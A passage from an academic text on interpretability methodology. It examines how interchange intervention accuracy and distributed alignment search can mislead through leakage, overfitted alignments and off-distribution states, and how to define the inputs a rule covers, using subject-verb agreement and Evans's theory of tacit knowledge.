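Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, report a score that illustrates the problem. Their network receives four lists of numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₄, and must answer True if both pairs match or neither does, much like the shape-matching network. One of their high-level models, which stores *x*₁ and computes the answer from it, had an IIA of around 50 per cent for every type of alignment they tried. They suspect that the alignments were not powerful enough to find the variable. A swapped-in *x*₁ almost never equals the base's *x*₂, so the high-level model treats the first pair as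 unequal after nearly every swap. If that pair was already unequal, the model's answer does not change. Assuming that it was unequal in half of the bases, an intervention with no effect would score 50 per cent, and the corrected score is zero.

One remedy is to use only informative pairs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) does this for agreement by pairing sentences that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The keys near the cabinet" and "The key near the cabinet". An intervention with no effect then scores zero, but these pairs make it very easy to copy too much.

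### Sources that pass on too much

When the base and source differ only in number, a swap that copies the whole noun "keys" can succeed even in a network that has memorised a verb for each noun. The earlier swap from "the keys" to "the key" is an example.

Leakage raises the score when the source resembles the base or the expected result in other respects and the swap passes on more than the target variable. A simple check is to score a full copy of the state on the same pairs. If the full copy does as well as the aligned part, a high score on these pairs is no evidence that the aligned part carries only the variable. The earlier design avoids this problem by using different verbs in the base and source, so a full copy would produce the source's verb.

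Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, built such a safeguard into every pair. They trained recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and carry a single state forward, to repeat random sequences of up to nine symbols. Their first high-level model has one variable for each position. To make a pair, they started from the sequence that the network should produce after the swap, say *b d a c*, and chose each position for swapping with probability one half. Suppose they chose the first and third:

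- The source keeps *b* and *a* in those positions and has random symbols in the others.
- The base keeps *d* and *c* and has random symbols in the first and third positions.

Neither input contains the answer, and copying everything from the source would produce the source's sequence. On these pairs, swaps succeeded every time in networks with 1,024 hidden units, 91 per cent of the time with 512, and 18 per cent with 256. Smaller networks scored close to zero, although they repeated sequences almost perfectly.

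Csordás and colleagues then tried a second high-level model, in which the network stores each symbol together with the next one. Changing one symbol now means replacing two stored pairs, so the source must also agree with the base on the symbols to either side. The score rose from 0.18 to 0.97 for 256 units, and from 0.01 to 0.54 for 128 units. The higher scores support a weaker claim, since Csordás and colleagues show that success with single symbols implies success with pairs. The source also supplies more of the answer than it did under the first model. They swapped only one symbol at a time, because swapping more would have replaced most of the state and made the task artificially easy.

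Since the symbols are random, knowing a symbol's neighbours doesn't help to guess it. In real words it does, so a source with the right neighbours may pass on useful information that has nothing to do with the variable. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, where they studied a recurrent network that repeats English words, given as phonemes (speech sounds). In their example, the edit changes the vowel of "plant" to give "plint". When each variable covers one position, the source shares only the new vowel with "plint", as "crisp" does, but when each variable covers two neighbouring positions, the source must share three sounds, as "flinch" does. Momeni and colleagues drew all the source's other sounds at random so that it would carry no context.

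Most swaps to or from a made-up word failed, but more than half of those between two real words succeeded:

| Pairs | One position per variable | Two positions per variable |
|---|---|---|
| Result is a made-up word | 0.000 | 0.173 |
| Result is a real word | 0.102 | 0.227 |
| Real words that differ in one sound | 0.568 | 0.704 |

Much of the jump in the last row probably comes from real words being easier for this network to produce, rather than from leakage. Momeni and colleagues also tested an edit that uses no source, so it can't leak context from one. It adds to the state a learned vector that represents the difference between the new sound and the old one, scaled according to position. The accuracy of its best version also rose, from 0.723 for made-up results to 0.996 for pairs of real words.

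Both designs keep unwanted context out of the source, but they differ in how strictly they test each swap. Csordás and colleagues often changed several positions at once and required the entire sequence to be right. If each position works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, swapping four together succeeds only 66 per cent of the time. Momeni and colleagues changed one position, which is more lenient, but a string of random phonemes is usually nothing like an English word, so the state it produces may be odd. They checked that the network repeats every base and every expected result correctly. Sources are worth checking too, since a swap could fail because the network never encoded the source properly.

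### Alignments that fit only the training pairs

In both experiments a program learned the alignment from examples, using versions of distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that Geiger and colleagues developed. A network's state at some point is a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with many dimensions. A variable such as Number need not correspond to any single hidden unit. It may correspond to a direction in this space that involves all of them. DAS looks for a rotation that lines this direction up with one of the axes, swaps the values along the chosen axes, and rotates back:

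$$\hat h = R^{\top}\big(m \odot R\,h_s + (1-m)\odot R\,h_b\big)$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the states from the base and the source, $R$ is the rotation, $m$ is 1 for the axes to be swapped and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Training adjusts $R$ to make the network's outputs after the swap match the high-level model's predictions as closely as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

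A rotation in *d* dimensions has *d*(*d* − 1)/2 adjustable numbers, so a rotation of the phoneme network's 256-dimensional state has 32,640. With that many, DAS can fit patterns that hold only in the training pairs. If the pairs contain only keys and dogs, for instance, it may find a direction that separates "key" and "dog" from "keys" and "dogs" but doesn't separate "child" from "children". The score on the training pairs will then overestimate the score for the rule.

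Experimenters guard against this by testing on pairs they did not use for training, but the strength of the test depends on how new these pairs are. New combinations of the same sentences are hardly a test. Pairs with new nouns are a better one, and pairs with new sentence templates are better still, such as "the keys that the man lost" after training on "the keys near the cabinet".

Sutter and colleagues show how badly things can go when the alignment is free to be more complicated than a rotation. They prove that, under five assumptions, *any* algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of *any* network that solves it, in the sense that matters for interchange interventions. They assume that:

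- the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on;
- different inputs always put each layer into different states;
- each layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the variables;
- the network solves the task.

The reason is roughly that, if every input has its own state, a sufficiently complicated alignment can identify the input from the state. It can then make each swap end in a state that yields whatever output the high-level model predicts, with the network contributing very little. Such an alignment is like the list theory of Evans's language, except that the list is in the experimenter's alignment instead of the speaker's head.

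A proof that such an alignment exists doesn't show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one. They used sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Anna". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. They trained a small neural network as the alignment for Pythia language models of several sizes. This alignment reached an IIA of 100 per cent on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. No one would say that an untrained network tacitly knows how to work out who received the drink.

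These perfect scores came from test pairs that were not in the training data, so holding out pairs did not expose the problem. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, however, the alignment failed and IIA was low. This second test is much more relevant to a claim about a rule, because someone who knows the rule can apply it to people they have never heard of.

Restricting alignments to rotations makes the score a better guide to what the network has learned. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a rotation's score roughly followed the model's own progress on the task, whereas a more complicated alignment scored close to 100 per cent throughout training. Yet even the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's ordinary accuracy, which suggests that the rotation was partly learning the task itself. A useful control is to fit the same type of alignment to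 an untrained copy of the network, since its score there can't be evidence of anything the network has learned.

A fitted alignment can still mislead in one way after it has been tested on new words and compared with an untrained copy of the model. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues constructed a case in which a swap yields the expected answer through a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice. More test pairs of the same kind would not settle the dispute, because the dormant pathway gives the expected answer on those pairs too.

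Liu and Chen tested this by adding such pathways to four language models. The added units are inactive on all the test sentences, so the models behave exactly as before, but the units can activate when an intervention pushes the state beyond its normal range. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models, tested it on new pairs, and then turned the pathways off to see which successes depended on them. When DAS was trained to change the gender of a pronoun, three of the four types of pathway dominated between 81 and 100 per cent of its successes. For subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 small but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model they tested.

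These pathways were artificial, but Liu and Chen also looked at the original models, where at most 0.8 per cent of successful swaps and other standard interventions relied on activity outside the normal range of individual units. This seems to favour Wu's side of the dispute, but the measure misses most misleading successes in the fourth type of pathway, in which every unit stays within its own range and only the combination is unusual. When Liu and Chen tried it on that type, it caught at most 2.6 per cent of them.

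### Swaps that fail for reasons unrelated to the rule

Most of the distortions described so far raise the score. The test can also give a low score to a network that has the right internal variable.

The answer format can affect the score. If the experimenter accepts only "are", then "were" counts as a failure, although it is also plural. Requiring an exact match is also strict for long answers, even when their format is obvious. A network that gets each of five phonemes right 95 per cent of the time, independently, gets the whole word right only 77 per cent of the time. Liu and Chen avoid the first problem by comparing two words, such as "is" and "are", and counting a success if the expected one is more probable. However, a network in a damaged state may give both words a tiny probability and still rank them correctly half the time. Reporting both the strict and the lenient score makes it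 easier to tell whether a low score is due to the format.

Rare words are another cause. A network trained on very few examples of "addenda" may not encode it as plural, so there is no plural number to copy. Testing the network on such words before any swap can reveal this problem, although keeping only the inputs it answers correctly affects which cases the rule covers. It also helps to test the sentence that the swap is meant to imitate. If the network chooses the wrong verb when "the addenda" is an ordinary input, it is unreasonable to expect the right verb after a swap that makes "the addendum" plural.

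Checking that the network can repeat each expected result by itself may not be enough. In the phoneme experiment it could repeat them all, but the edits still failed more often when the result was not a possible English word. When Momeni and colleagues replaced sounds at random, the edit without a source succeeded 72.2 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 77.2 per cent when they removed results with two-sound sequences that never occur in the training words, and to 86.6 per cent when they removed those with unattested three-sound sequences. All three figures are correct, but the lowest is the most relevant to whether the network has a general way of storing sounds by position, because the filters remove the cases that differ most from memorised words.

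### States the network never produces by itself

An interchange intervention copies values that the network produces, but it combines values from two different runs, and the combination may be new. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show geometrically how easily this happens. Suppose the normal states for plural subjects fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, including the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, if one tries enough pairs, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, because in such a box every combination of values already occurs naturally.

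Interventions also produce states unlike the normal ones in practice. Grant and colleagues tested three common methods, including DAS. For each method, the altered states differed more from normal states than two samples of normal states differed from each other.

A new combination is often harmless. If the rest of the network ignores the direction in which the state is unusual, that direction doesn't affect the output. But the rest of the network may also process an unfamiliar state incorrectly, and then the swap fails even though the aligned part carries the right variable. In a small artificial task, Grant and colleagues fitted alignments to some classes of input and tested them on others. The further the altered states were from normal ones during fitting, the lower the IIA was on the other classes, and this distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in that IIA.

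Unusual states can also raise the score. Grant and colleagues give an example with a layer of three units whose total activity decides between class A and class B. The third unit is inactive for every normal input. They add the average difference between the two classes to the states of class B, which is a cruder intervention than a swap. The network then classifies both class B inputs as class A, as intended, but for one of them only the third unit is active, so that result is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

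They extend this example with an input that represents context, to show why the contexts in a test matter. When the value of that input is low, the altered state still yields class A, but when it is somewhat higher, the altered state yields a third class, C, which normal states would not yield at those values. An experimenter who tested only low values would see perfect success. For agreement, this means trying the same swap with different continuations, such as one with the verb straight after the subject and one with a phrase between them.

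One way to keep the altered states normal is to add a penalty when fitting the alignment. Grant and colleagues penalise the distance between the altered state and the average of normal states whose variables have the values the swap should produce. For example, if the swap should turn "the key" into a plural, the result should resemble the states for ordinary plural subjects. In their artificial task, fitting with this penalty alone cut the distance between altered and normal states from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA remained above 0.99. They also reduced the distance in a large language model without losing accuracy, as long as the penalty was small.

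However, measuring distance at the place of the swap does not reliably identify misleading successes. In Liu and Chen's experiment on gender, successes that depended on an artificial pathway were usually closer to the normal states, by two common measures of distance, than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change is enough to activate such a pathway, whereas the normal mechanism may need a larger one. They had more success with a test applied later in the network, which forces each later unit back into its range in normal runs with the same output and measures how much of the decision disappears. This test worked well for the three types of pathway in which individual units leave their normal range, but unreliably for the fourth.

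Liu and Chen used the same idea as a penalty, training DAS on GPT-2 small to keep later activity close to normal. The share of successes that depended mainly on an artificial pathway dropped from nearly all to less than 5 per cent on the gender task, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. So DAS could find the normal mechanism, but without the penalty it mostly found the artificial pathway.

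### What a report of IIA should state

Grant and colleagues ask experimenters to report how far their interventions move the network's state and to test whether the effects depend on context. For a claim about a rule, a reader also needs to know how the experimenter chose the pairs and fitted the alignment. A report should state:

- how the experimenter drew bases, sources and the variables to swap, how common each value of each variable was, which inputs the experimenter discarded, and how long the inputs were;
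- the success rate on informative pairs, separately for each direction of change, and the success rate on uninformative pairs;
- what the source has in common with the base and with the expected result, and what a full copy of the state scores on the same pairs;
- what type of alignment the experimenter fitted and on which pairs, with scores for new words and new templates, and the score of the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network;
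- what counts as a correct output, and how often the unaltered network gives that output when it receives the intended sentence as an ordinary input;
- how many different words and templates the pairs contain, since 10,000 pairs made from 20 nouns are still a test of 20 nouns;
- how far the altered states are from normal ones, on a scale that readers can interpret. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged networks, gives the size of each change relative to the normal variation between prompts: 6 to 13 per cent of it in an early layer and up to 60 per cent in a late one.

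## Which inputs count as falling under the rule

A failed swap on "the committee" counts against a common cause for agreement only if "the committee" belongs in the test. An experimenter can decide this by the grammar and include every string to which the grammar assigns the relevant structure. They can instead go by behaviour and include only the inputs that the network answers correctly, or by mechanism and include only inputs between which swaps succeed. In a network that handles agreement well, all of these methods include "the keys" and "the dogs". They come apart on less ordinary inputs:

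- "The key to the cabinets" has a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb.
- "John and Mary" is a plural subject without a plural noun in it.
- "The committee" usually takes "is" in American English, but either "is" or "are" in British English.
- "The blickets" contains a made-up word with a plural ending.
- "Keys the near" has no structure in any grammar of English.

### Going by the grammar

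The grammar seems the natural way to decide which inputs fall under the rule, because it classifies them before anyone runs the network. But the experimenter must first say exactly which rule they mean. The rule could be that the verb agrees with the subject, or that it agrees with the subject's head noun, which is "key" in "the key to the cabinets". The two rules give the same verb for every subject built around a single noun. "John and Mary" falls under only the first rule, because it has no single head noun. If a swap fails there, that is evidence against a common cause for the subject rule, but not against one for the head-noun rule.

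Collective nouns such as "the committee" need a different decision. If the high-level model always predicts "is", many correct British answers ("the committee are") will count as errors. If it accepts both verbs, hardly any answer can be wrong, so the pair tests nothing. It seems best to leave collective nouns out of the score, or to use a network trained mostly on one variety of English.

Nonsense nouns clearly belong, since a rule about nouns should apply to ones nobody has met before, and a memorised list of nouns can't cover them. But language models split unfamiliar words into several tokens, so an alignment fitted to single-token nouns may target the wrong place for grammatical number when "blickets" is split into three.

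The grammar excludes "keys the near", but the network will still predict a next word, and the state that carries number may well influence that prediction. Budding says that a common causal factor should take part in all the transitions of a given type and in no others. It would be too strict to fail a number state on this requirement because it also affects the verb after a garbled string. English speakers who hear "keys near cabinet" from a beginner would probably expect "are" too, and nobody would conclude that those speakers don't know the rule. Ungrammatical strings should therefore not affect the score, though they are useful for finding out how far a state's influence extends.

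The main difficulty with going by the grammar is that networks make mistakes on inputs the rule covers. Each mistake counts against the common cause, unless the experimenter can excuse it as a failure of performance. The term comes from Noam Chomsky, who distinguished what speakers know from what they manage to do when they are tired, hurried or short of memory. People who write "the key to the cabinets are" often correct it on a second reading. A network doesn't get tired, and it gives the same probabilities for the same input every time, so the experimenter needs a different excuse.

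Suppose a network produces "are" after "the key to the cabinets", and the experimenter attributes the error to the plural noun "cabinets". This excuse is principled if it predicts errors on new sentences, and if the errors go away when "cabinets" becomes "cabinet". "The network fails on difficult sentences" is a poor excuse if the only evidence that a sentence is difficult is that the network fails on it.

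An experimenter can also test where the error arose by copying the state of the aligned part after "the key to the cabinets" into a run on "the dogs". If the network then produces "is", the aligned part had correctly stored the subject as singular, and something else in the original run overrode it. If the network still produces "are", but the same swap works with "the key" as the source, the intervening noun has probably changed the number stored in the aligned part. In that case the wrong verb came from the same state that produces the right verbs, so the error is compatible with a common cause, even though the network misapplied the rule. The error counts much more heavily against a common cause if the verb after "the key to the cabinets" stays the same whatever value the experimenter puts into the aligned part.

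An excuse for a network's errors becomes less convincing as it covers more cases. If the network gets the verb wrong *whenever* a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb, it is following the rule "agree with the nearest noun" rather than making mistakes in applying the correct rule.

Another option is to include the errors in the high-level model. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) points out that IIA can reach 100 per cent for an imperfect network if the high-level model explains the network's mistakes. For agreement, such a model might have a second variable for the number of the intervening noun, and a condition under which this variable determines the verb. Swaps can then test this explanation of the errors.

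### Going by behaviour

Many studies keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, which leaves no errors to excuse. But this filter can remove exactly the inputs that distinguish one rule from another.

Suppose half the sentences contain an intervening noun, and half of those nouns differ in number from the subject. The network that agrees with the nearest noun then gets 75 per cent of the sentences right. An experimenter tests the hypothesis that this network agrees with the subject, but the part they align with the subject's number actually carries the nearest noun's number. A swap succeeds only if the source's subject and nearest noun have the same number, so the IIA is 0.75. If the experimenter discards the sentences the network gets wrong, the subject and nearest noun always match in number, and the false hypothesis gets a perfect IIA of 1.

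The filter also keeps inputs that the network gets right by chance. If the network guesses between two verbs on nonsense words, about half of those inputs stay in the domain. And the filter can't be applied to "the committee" or "keys the near" until someone specifies the correct answer.

Wu and colleagues tested what happens on the inputs that such a filter removes. They studied Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with seven billion parameters. Each prompt gave Alpaca a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to answer yes if the amount was in the range and no otherwise. Their high-level model has two true-or-false variables, whether the amount is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and outputs yes if both are true. Alpaca answered 85 per cent of the prompts correctly. Wu and colleagues looked for the two variables at many positions and layers, and the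 best IIA was 0.86. It rose to 0.88 when they kept only the inputs that Alpaca answered correctly.

They then collected 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, so its ordinary accuracy on them was zero. The best IIA on these inputs was still 0.71. Swaps also worked well in largely the same places in the network as before, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two sets of scores. Wu and colleagues inferred that Alpaca uses the same internal mechanisms on these inputs and may only narrowly miss the right answer.

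Zero is the wrong baseline for the 0.71, however, because a swap that has no effect can still succeed on inputs the network gets wrong. It leaves the wrong answer in place, and with only two possible answers, the wrong answer for the base input is the right one for any swap that should change the correct answer. A useless swap therefore succeeds on all the informative pairs and fails on all the uninformative ones, the reverse of what it does on correct inputs. If a share *a* of the pairs is uninformative, it scores 1 − *a*. In the main experiment, randomly chosen directions scored about 0.50, which suggests that *a* is about one half. If the same is true of the 1,000 wrong inputs, a useless swap would score about 0.50 there too. The 0.71 is still higher, but it is slightly inflated because it was picked as the best of many scores.

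The correlation is better evidence, because a useless swap would score about the same everywhere and not reproduce the pattern of good and bad places. There is also a plausible way for swaps to succeed on these inputs. Suppose Alpaca wrongly treats $3.50 as below a lower bound of $3.40, but combines its two checks correctly. Replacing the result of the faulty check with a correct one from another input would then repair the answer. If so, the errors should cluster near the bounds, which is easy to check.

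So a domain defined by behaviour probably leaves out inputs that the mechanism processes. Wu and colleagues also used a milder restriction that avoids much of this problem. Alpaca did badly when the price range was very narrow or very wide, so they used only ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide. Even so, anyone can tell whether a new input is within these limits without running the network.

### Going by mechanism

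Li and colleagues let the swaps themselves sort the inputs. Their procedure, which they call bucketing, works like this:

1. Keep the inputs that the network answers correctly, and fix an alignment.
2. Try the swap between every two inputs, in both directions.
3. Draw a graph with one point for each input. Connect two points if the swaps succeed both ways, for every variable in the high-level model.
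4. Find a large group in which at least 98 per cent of the possible connections exist. Remove it and look for another. The inputs left at the end form a group of their own.
5. Train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to, and test it on inputs that played no part in the sorting.

A clique is a group in which every pair is connected. Finding the largest clique is intractable in general, so the search uses an approximate method that may miss it. The search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn and adds one input at a time, always choosing the one that keeps the group most densely connected.

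The toy logic task shows what kind of groups to expect. The right answer there is "*c* or *o*₃" but the aligned state carries only *o*₃, so swaps between two inputs with the same *c* always succeed. If *c* differs, the swaps succeed in both directions only when *o*₃ is true in both inputs. This makes three cliques that no further input can join:

| Clique | Share of inputs if *o*₃ is true in 50% | Share of inputs if *o*₃ is true in 80% | Right answers in the clique |
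|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs with *c* false | 0.75 | 0.75 | True or False, depending on *o*₃ |
| All inputs with *c* true | 0.25 | 0.25 | Always True |
| All inputs with *o*₃ true | 0.50 | 0.80 | Always True |

(The shares assume that *c* is true in a quarter of the inputs.) Li and colleagues found the first clique and then the second, as the middle column would suggest. The first is a real discovery because the abstraction is exact within it. In the other two, the answer is always True, so every swap is uninformative, even if it succeeds. If *o*₃ had been true in 80 per cent of the inputs, the largest clique would have been one of these two. A domain fixed by mechanism therefore depends partly on how often each kind of input occurs in the sample, although it was supposed to depend only on the network.

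There is a more basic objection. If the experimenter picks the domain by picking the swaps that succeed, then of course the swaps in the domain succeed. Even pure chance produces such groups. Take 500 inputs and connect each pair by tossing a coin. The expected number of cliques with *k* members is

$$\binom{500}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k(k-1)/2}$$

which is about 55 for *k* = 13 and about 0.2 for *k* = 14. So there will very probably be a group of 13 inputs with a perfect score and nothing in common.

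One reply is to require more of a group than successful swaps. We should also be able to describe the group without mentioning swaps, and use that description to predict which new inputs belong. The 13 inputs fail this test because any new input would connect to about half of them. The inputs with *c* false pass it. Li and colleagues trained one classifier on the truth values of *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃ and another on features of the network's internal state, and both predicted the groups of new inputs well. In another of their experiments, the groups corresponded to an item's position in a list.

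Testing on new members also showed that one result in the Alpaca study was due to chance. Wu and colleagues fitted alignments to a network of the same kind with random weights, and some reached an IIA of 0.69, but this fell to zero when the instructions or the context changed. With the trained Alpaca, an alignment fitted to the range from $5.49 to $8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 there and 0.95 on the range from $2.51 to $5.51, which had not been used in fitting.

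But a group can pass this test without being evidence of a common cause, as another experiment by Li and colleagues shows. They gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "People in Paris speak", and looked for the part of its state that carries a city's language. Their fitting method rewarded swaps that changed the language and swaps that left the city's other attributes, such as its continent and time zone, unchanged. On new pairs, the IIA was only 14.3 per cent. Bucketing then produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent. The remaining cities formed a loose group with a very low score. A classifier predicted which group new cities belonged to with 90 per cent accuracy.

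These groups are easy to describe and they predict new members, but the pairs within a language are uninformative. A swap from Madrid to Lima should leave the answer at Spanish, so a swap that has no effect counts as a success. An alignment that did nothing would therefore connect every city to the others with the same language, and the largest groups would be those of the most common languages. For example, if a quarter of the cities spoke English, a fifth spoke Spanish and each of the rest had its own language, such an alignment would connect about 10 per cent of all pairs (0.25² + 0.2² ≈ 0.10), which is roughly the density Li and colleagues report.

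They conclude that the alignment separates a few major languages but does not capture language in general. Even this may claim too much, because the groups don't show that the aligned part carries any information about language. Successful swaps from an English-speaking city to a Spanish-speaking one would show this, but the alignment mostly failed on swaps between languages.

The reply to the circularity objection must therefore also require that many swaps within the group change the answer. The description of the group also has to be independent of whether the swaps succeed. Li and colleagues' classifier for cities used the network's state at the same place where the swaps were made, so it could pick up whatever made them succeed. "Cities where people speak Spanish" is a better description, because one can check it in an atlas without looking at the network.

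With these conditions, bucketing is most useful for correcting the rule. Suppose that number swaps work among "the key", "the blickets" and "the key to the cabinets", but fail whenever they involve "John and Mary". The experimenter should report that the network has a common cause for the head-noun rule and handles joined subjects in some other way, rather than report a perfect score for the subject rule on a domain that excludes "John and Mary".

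### A shared property that engages the mechanism

Davies required the inputs under a rule to share a property that both marks them as inputs of that type and determines which process handles them. Budding gives the example of a unit, or a pattern of activity, that is active for every input about the Eiffel Tower and triggers the right mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations, which spread each item over many units, could not meet this condition because the pattern for a word changes with its context. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" produce somewhat different patterns, so there may be no one pattern that all inputs about coffee share. Different patterns might then engage different processes, in which case there would be no common cause.

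Budding weakens the condition. In a large language model, the embedding layer turns each word into a point in a many-dimensional space, and words with similar meanings end up close together. She argues that inputs don't need to share an identical property if they lie near one another, because nearness lets the network detect their similarity and process them in a similar way. She grants that it is hard to confirm that the processing is the same, and relies on indirect evidence, such as the edits that made a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

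Nearness is a poor way to draw a boundary, though. It comes in degrees, and Budding gives no cut-off. Worse, the closest points may be the wrong ones. For agreement, "keys" belongs with "dogs" because both are plural, but it is likely to be closer to "key", which has a similar meaning and occurs in similar contexts.

What matters for agreement is the position along one particular direction. Let *h* be the network's state after the subject, and suppose the rest of the network treats the subject as plural whenever

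$$w \cdot h > t$$

for some fixed direction *w* and threshold *t*. Two states can be extremely close and lie on opposite sides of the threshold. Two others can be as far apart as one likes, and still lie on the same side if they differ only in ways that don't affect *w* · *h*.

A network that works like this meets Davies's original condition, so the weaker one isn't needed. All plural subjects have exactly the same property, lying beyond the threshold, even though no two have the same pattern of activity. The argument from "coffee" shows only that this property can't be a fixed pattern of activity.

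This could become circular again, since all inputs that engage the mechanism trivially share the property of engaging it. To avoid this, an experimenter can estimate *w* and *t* from some nouns and then predict, before any swap, which side "the blickets" and "John and Mary" will fall on. Swaps can then show whether the network uses this direction.

Nearness can guarantee the same answer. If the network scores "are" above "is" by a margin *m* at one state, and this margin can't change by more than *L* per unit of distance, then every state closer than *m*/*L* also yields "are". But this distance varies between inputs and may be tiny. The guarantee also covers only the answer, so two neighbouring inputs could still get the same answer through different mechanisms.

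### Rare words and common words

Word frequency is a good test case for whether differences between inputs should divide a rule's domain. In at least one language model, rare words tend to occupy their own regions of the embedding space, and models often handle rare words less well. An experimenter might therefore expect separate mechanisms for rare and common words, even if the rule applies to all words alike.

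In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a division in a copying task. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The network should continue with the target. The words are random, so the rule is the same for any vocabulary. Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into bands by frequency in the training text and made prompts from each of four bands, plus a mixed set.

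They then extracted circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, by removing connections that barely affected the output. They did this for three fresh samples of words in each of the five conditions, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

Circuits from different frequency bands differed in structure. In the 410-million-parameter model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 44.6 per cent of their combined connections, compared with 43.0 per cent for two from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. Someone looking only at structure could easily conclude that frequency divides the domain.

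To see whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared, added those found in only one condition, and measured how much accuracy improved. In the 410-million-parameter model, the added connections raised accuracy by 45.0 percentage points on their own band and by 43.4 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on their own band, so connections found only for rare words were nearly as useful for common ones.

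Repeating the extraction on new words from the *same* band also produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three circuits, yet the circuits worked equally well on each other's test prompts. The network seems to have redundant routes, and the extraction keeps only some of them. Equating a common cause with one particular list of connections would therefore be a mistake.

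Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions between bands. In the four larger models, the IIA was at least 0.94 and hardly depended on whether base and source came from the same band. This is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks, because they copied the entire state at the last position and reported scores from the layer where this worked best, which was late in every model. By then the state probably contains the answer, so two separate copying mechanisms would pass the same test if their outputs had the same format.

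Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether these methods could detect separate mechanisms by training small networks on a task with two rules. One cue word meant the network should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should answer from a memorised table. Six of the ten networks learned both rules and were shown, by disabling components, to use different parts for each. In these six, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, while circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly. So the transfer test can tell separate mechanisms apart, at least when they are as different as copying and looking something up.

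It might miss a subtler difference. The home band had an advantage of about two percentage points. This disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the removed connections with zeros, but that change also reduced the larger models' accuracy to almost nothing. The circuits show only which components connect, so two mechanisms that use the same components in different ways would look identical. The rarest band had too few suitable words for the main analysis, so the analysis is even further from covering nonsense words.

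One real difference between rare and common words was that the network's prediction settled later for rare words, after 78 to 90 per cent of the layers, compared with 61 to 72 per cent for common ones. A swap at a fixed layer could therefore succeed for common words and fail for rare ones only because the network needs more layers to process rare words. An experimenter who counted only words with successful swaps as falling under the rule would then exclude rare words, even though the network does apply the rule to them.

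Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the transfer test on subject-verb agreement, using prompts in which a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and "is" or "are". Connections specific to one band were 94 to 99 per cent as useful on the others, and only one of the five models showed a statistically reliable advantage for the connections' own band, of 1.9 percentage points. Rare and common subjects therefore seem to share a mechanism here too. But because every prompt had an intervening noun, the experiment can't show whether "the key" and "the key to the cabinets" share a mechanism. Testing that would require extracting a circuit from one kind of sentence and trying it on the other, or swapping grammatical number between the two kinds.

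## What one cause means when a rule applies to its own output

"The key" can become "the key to the cabinets", which can become "the key to the cabinets in the rooms", and so on. Rules that allow this set no limit on the length of a phrase. Evans's language of one hundred sentences has no such rule, but adding a single word would introduce one.

### Adding "not" to Evans's language

Suppose the word "not" can follow any sentence of Evans's language, and the result is again a sentence. *Fa* (John is bald) then gives *Fa* not, *Fa* not not, and so on without end. (English usually puts negations earlier, but here they come last so that someone reading from left to right meets the words in the order in which they take effect.) The list theory now needs infinitely many axioms, while the word-by-word theory needs only one more: a sentence followed by "not" is true if and only if the sentence by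 itself is not true.

This rules out the full list for any finite speaker who understands every sentence. Wright, who defends a constraint of this kind, compares a theory of meaning to a program that would let a machine find its way home as pigeons do. He says we don't understand what it would mean to build a computer that held infinitely many independent items of information without a finite set of axioms for them. But some finite rivals remain. One speaker might have memorised every sentence with up to six negations and guess when there are more. Another might count the negations and check whether the number is even, without working out the truth value of any sentence along the way.

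In the hundred-sentence example, Evans defined dispositions only for names and predicates. But his general proposal was one disposition for each expression that has its own axiom, so "not" should have one too. Modelled on his other clauses, it might read:

> A speaker tacitly knows the rule for "not" if and only if the speaker has the following disposition. For any sentence S and condition P, if the speaker is disposed to take S to be true just when P holds, then on hearing S followed by "not", the speaker will take the whole sentence to be true just when P does not hold.

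Wright's complaint about circularity is less of a problem here. The clause explains how the speaker handles a sentence in terms of how they handle a shorter one, so after finitely many steps the explanation reaches a sentence without "not".

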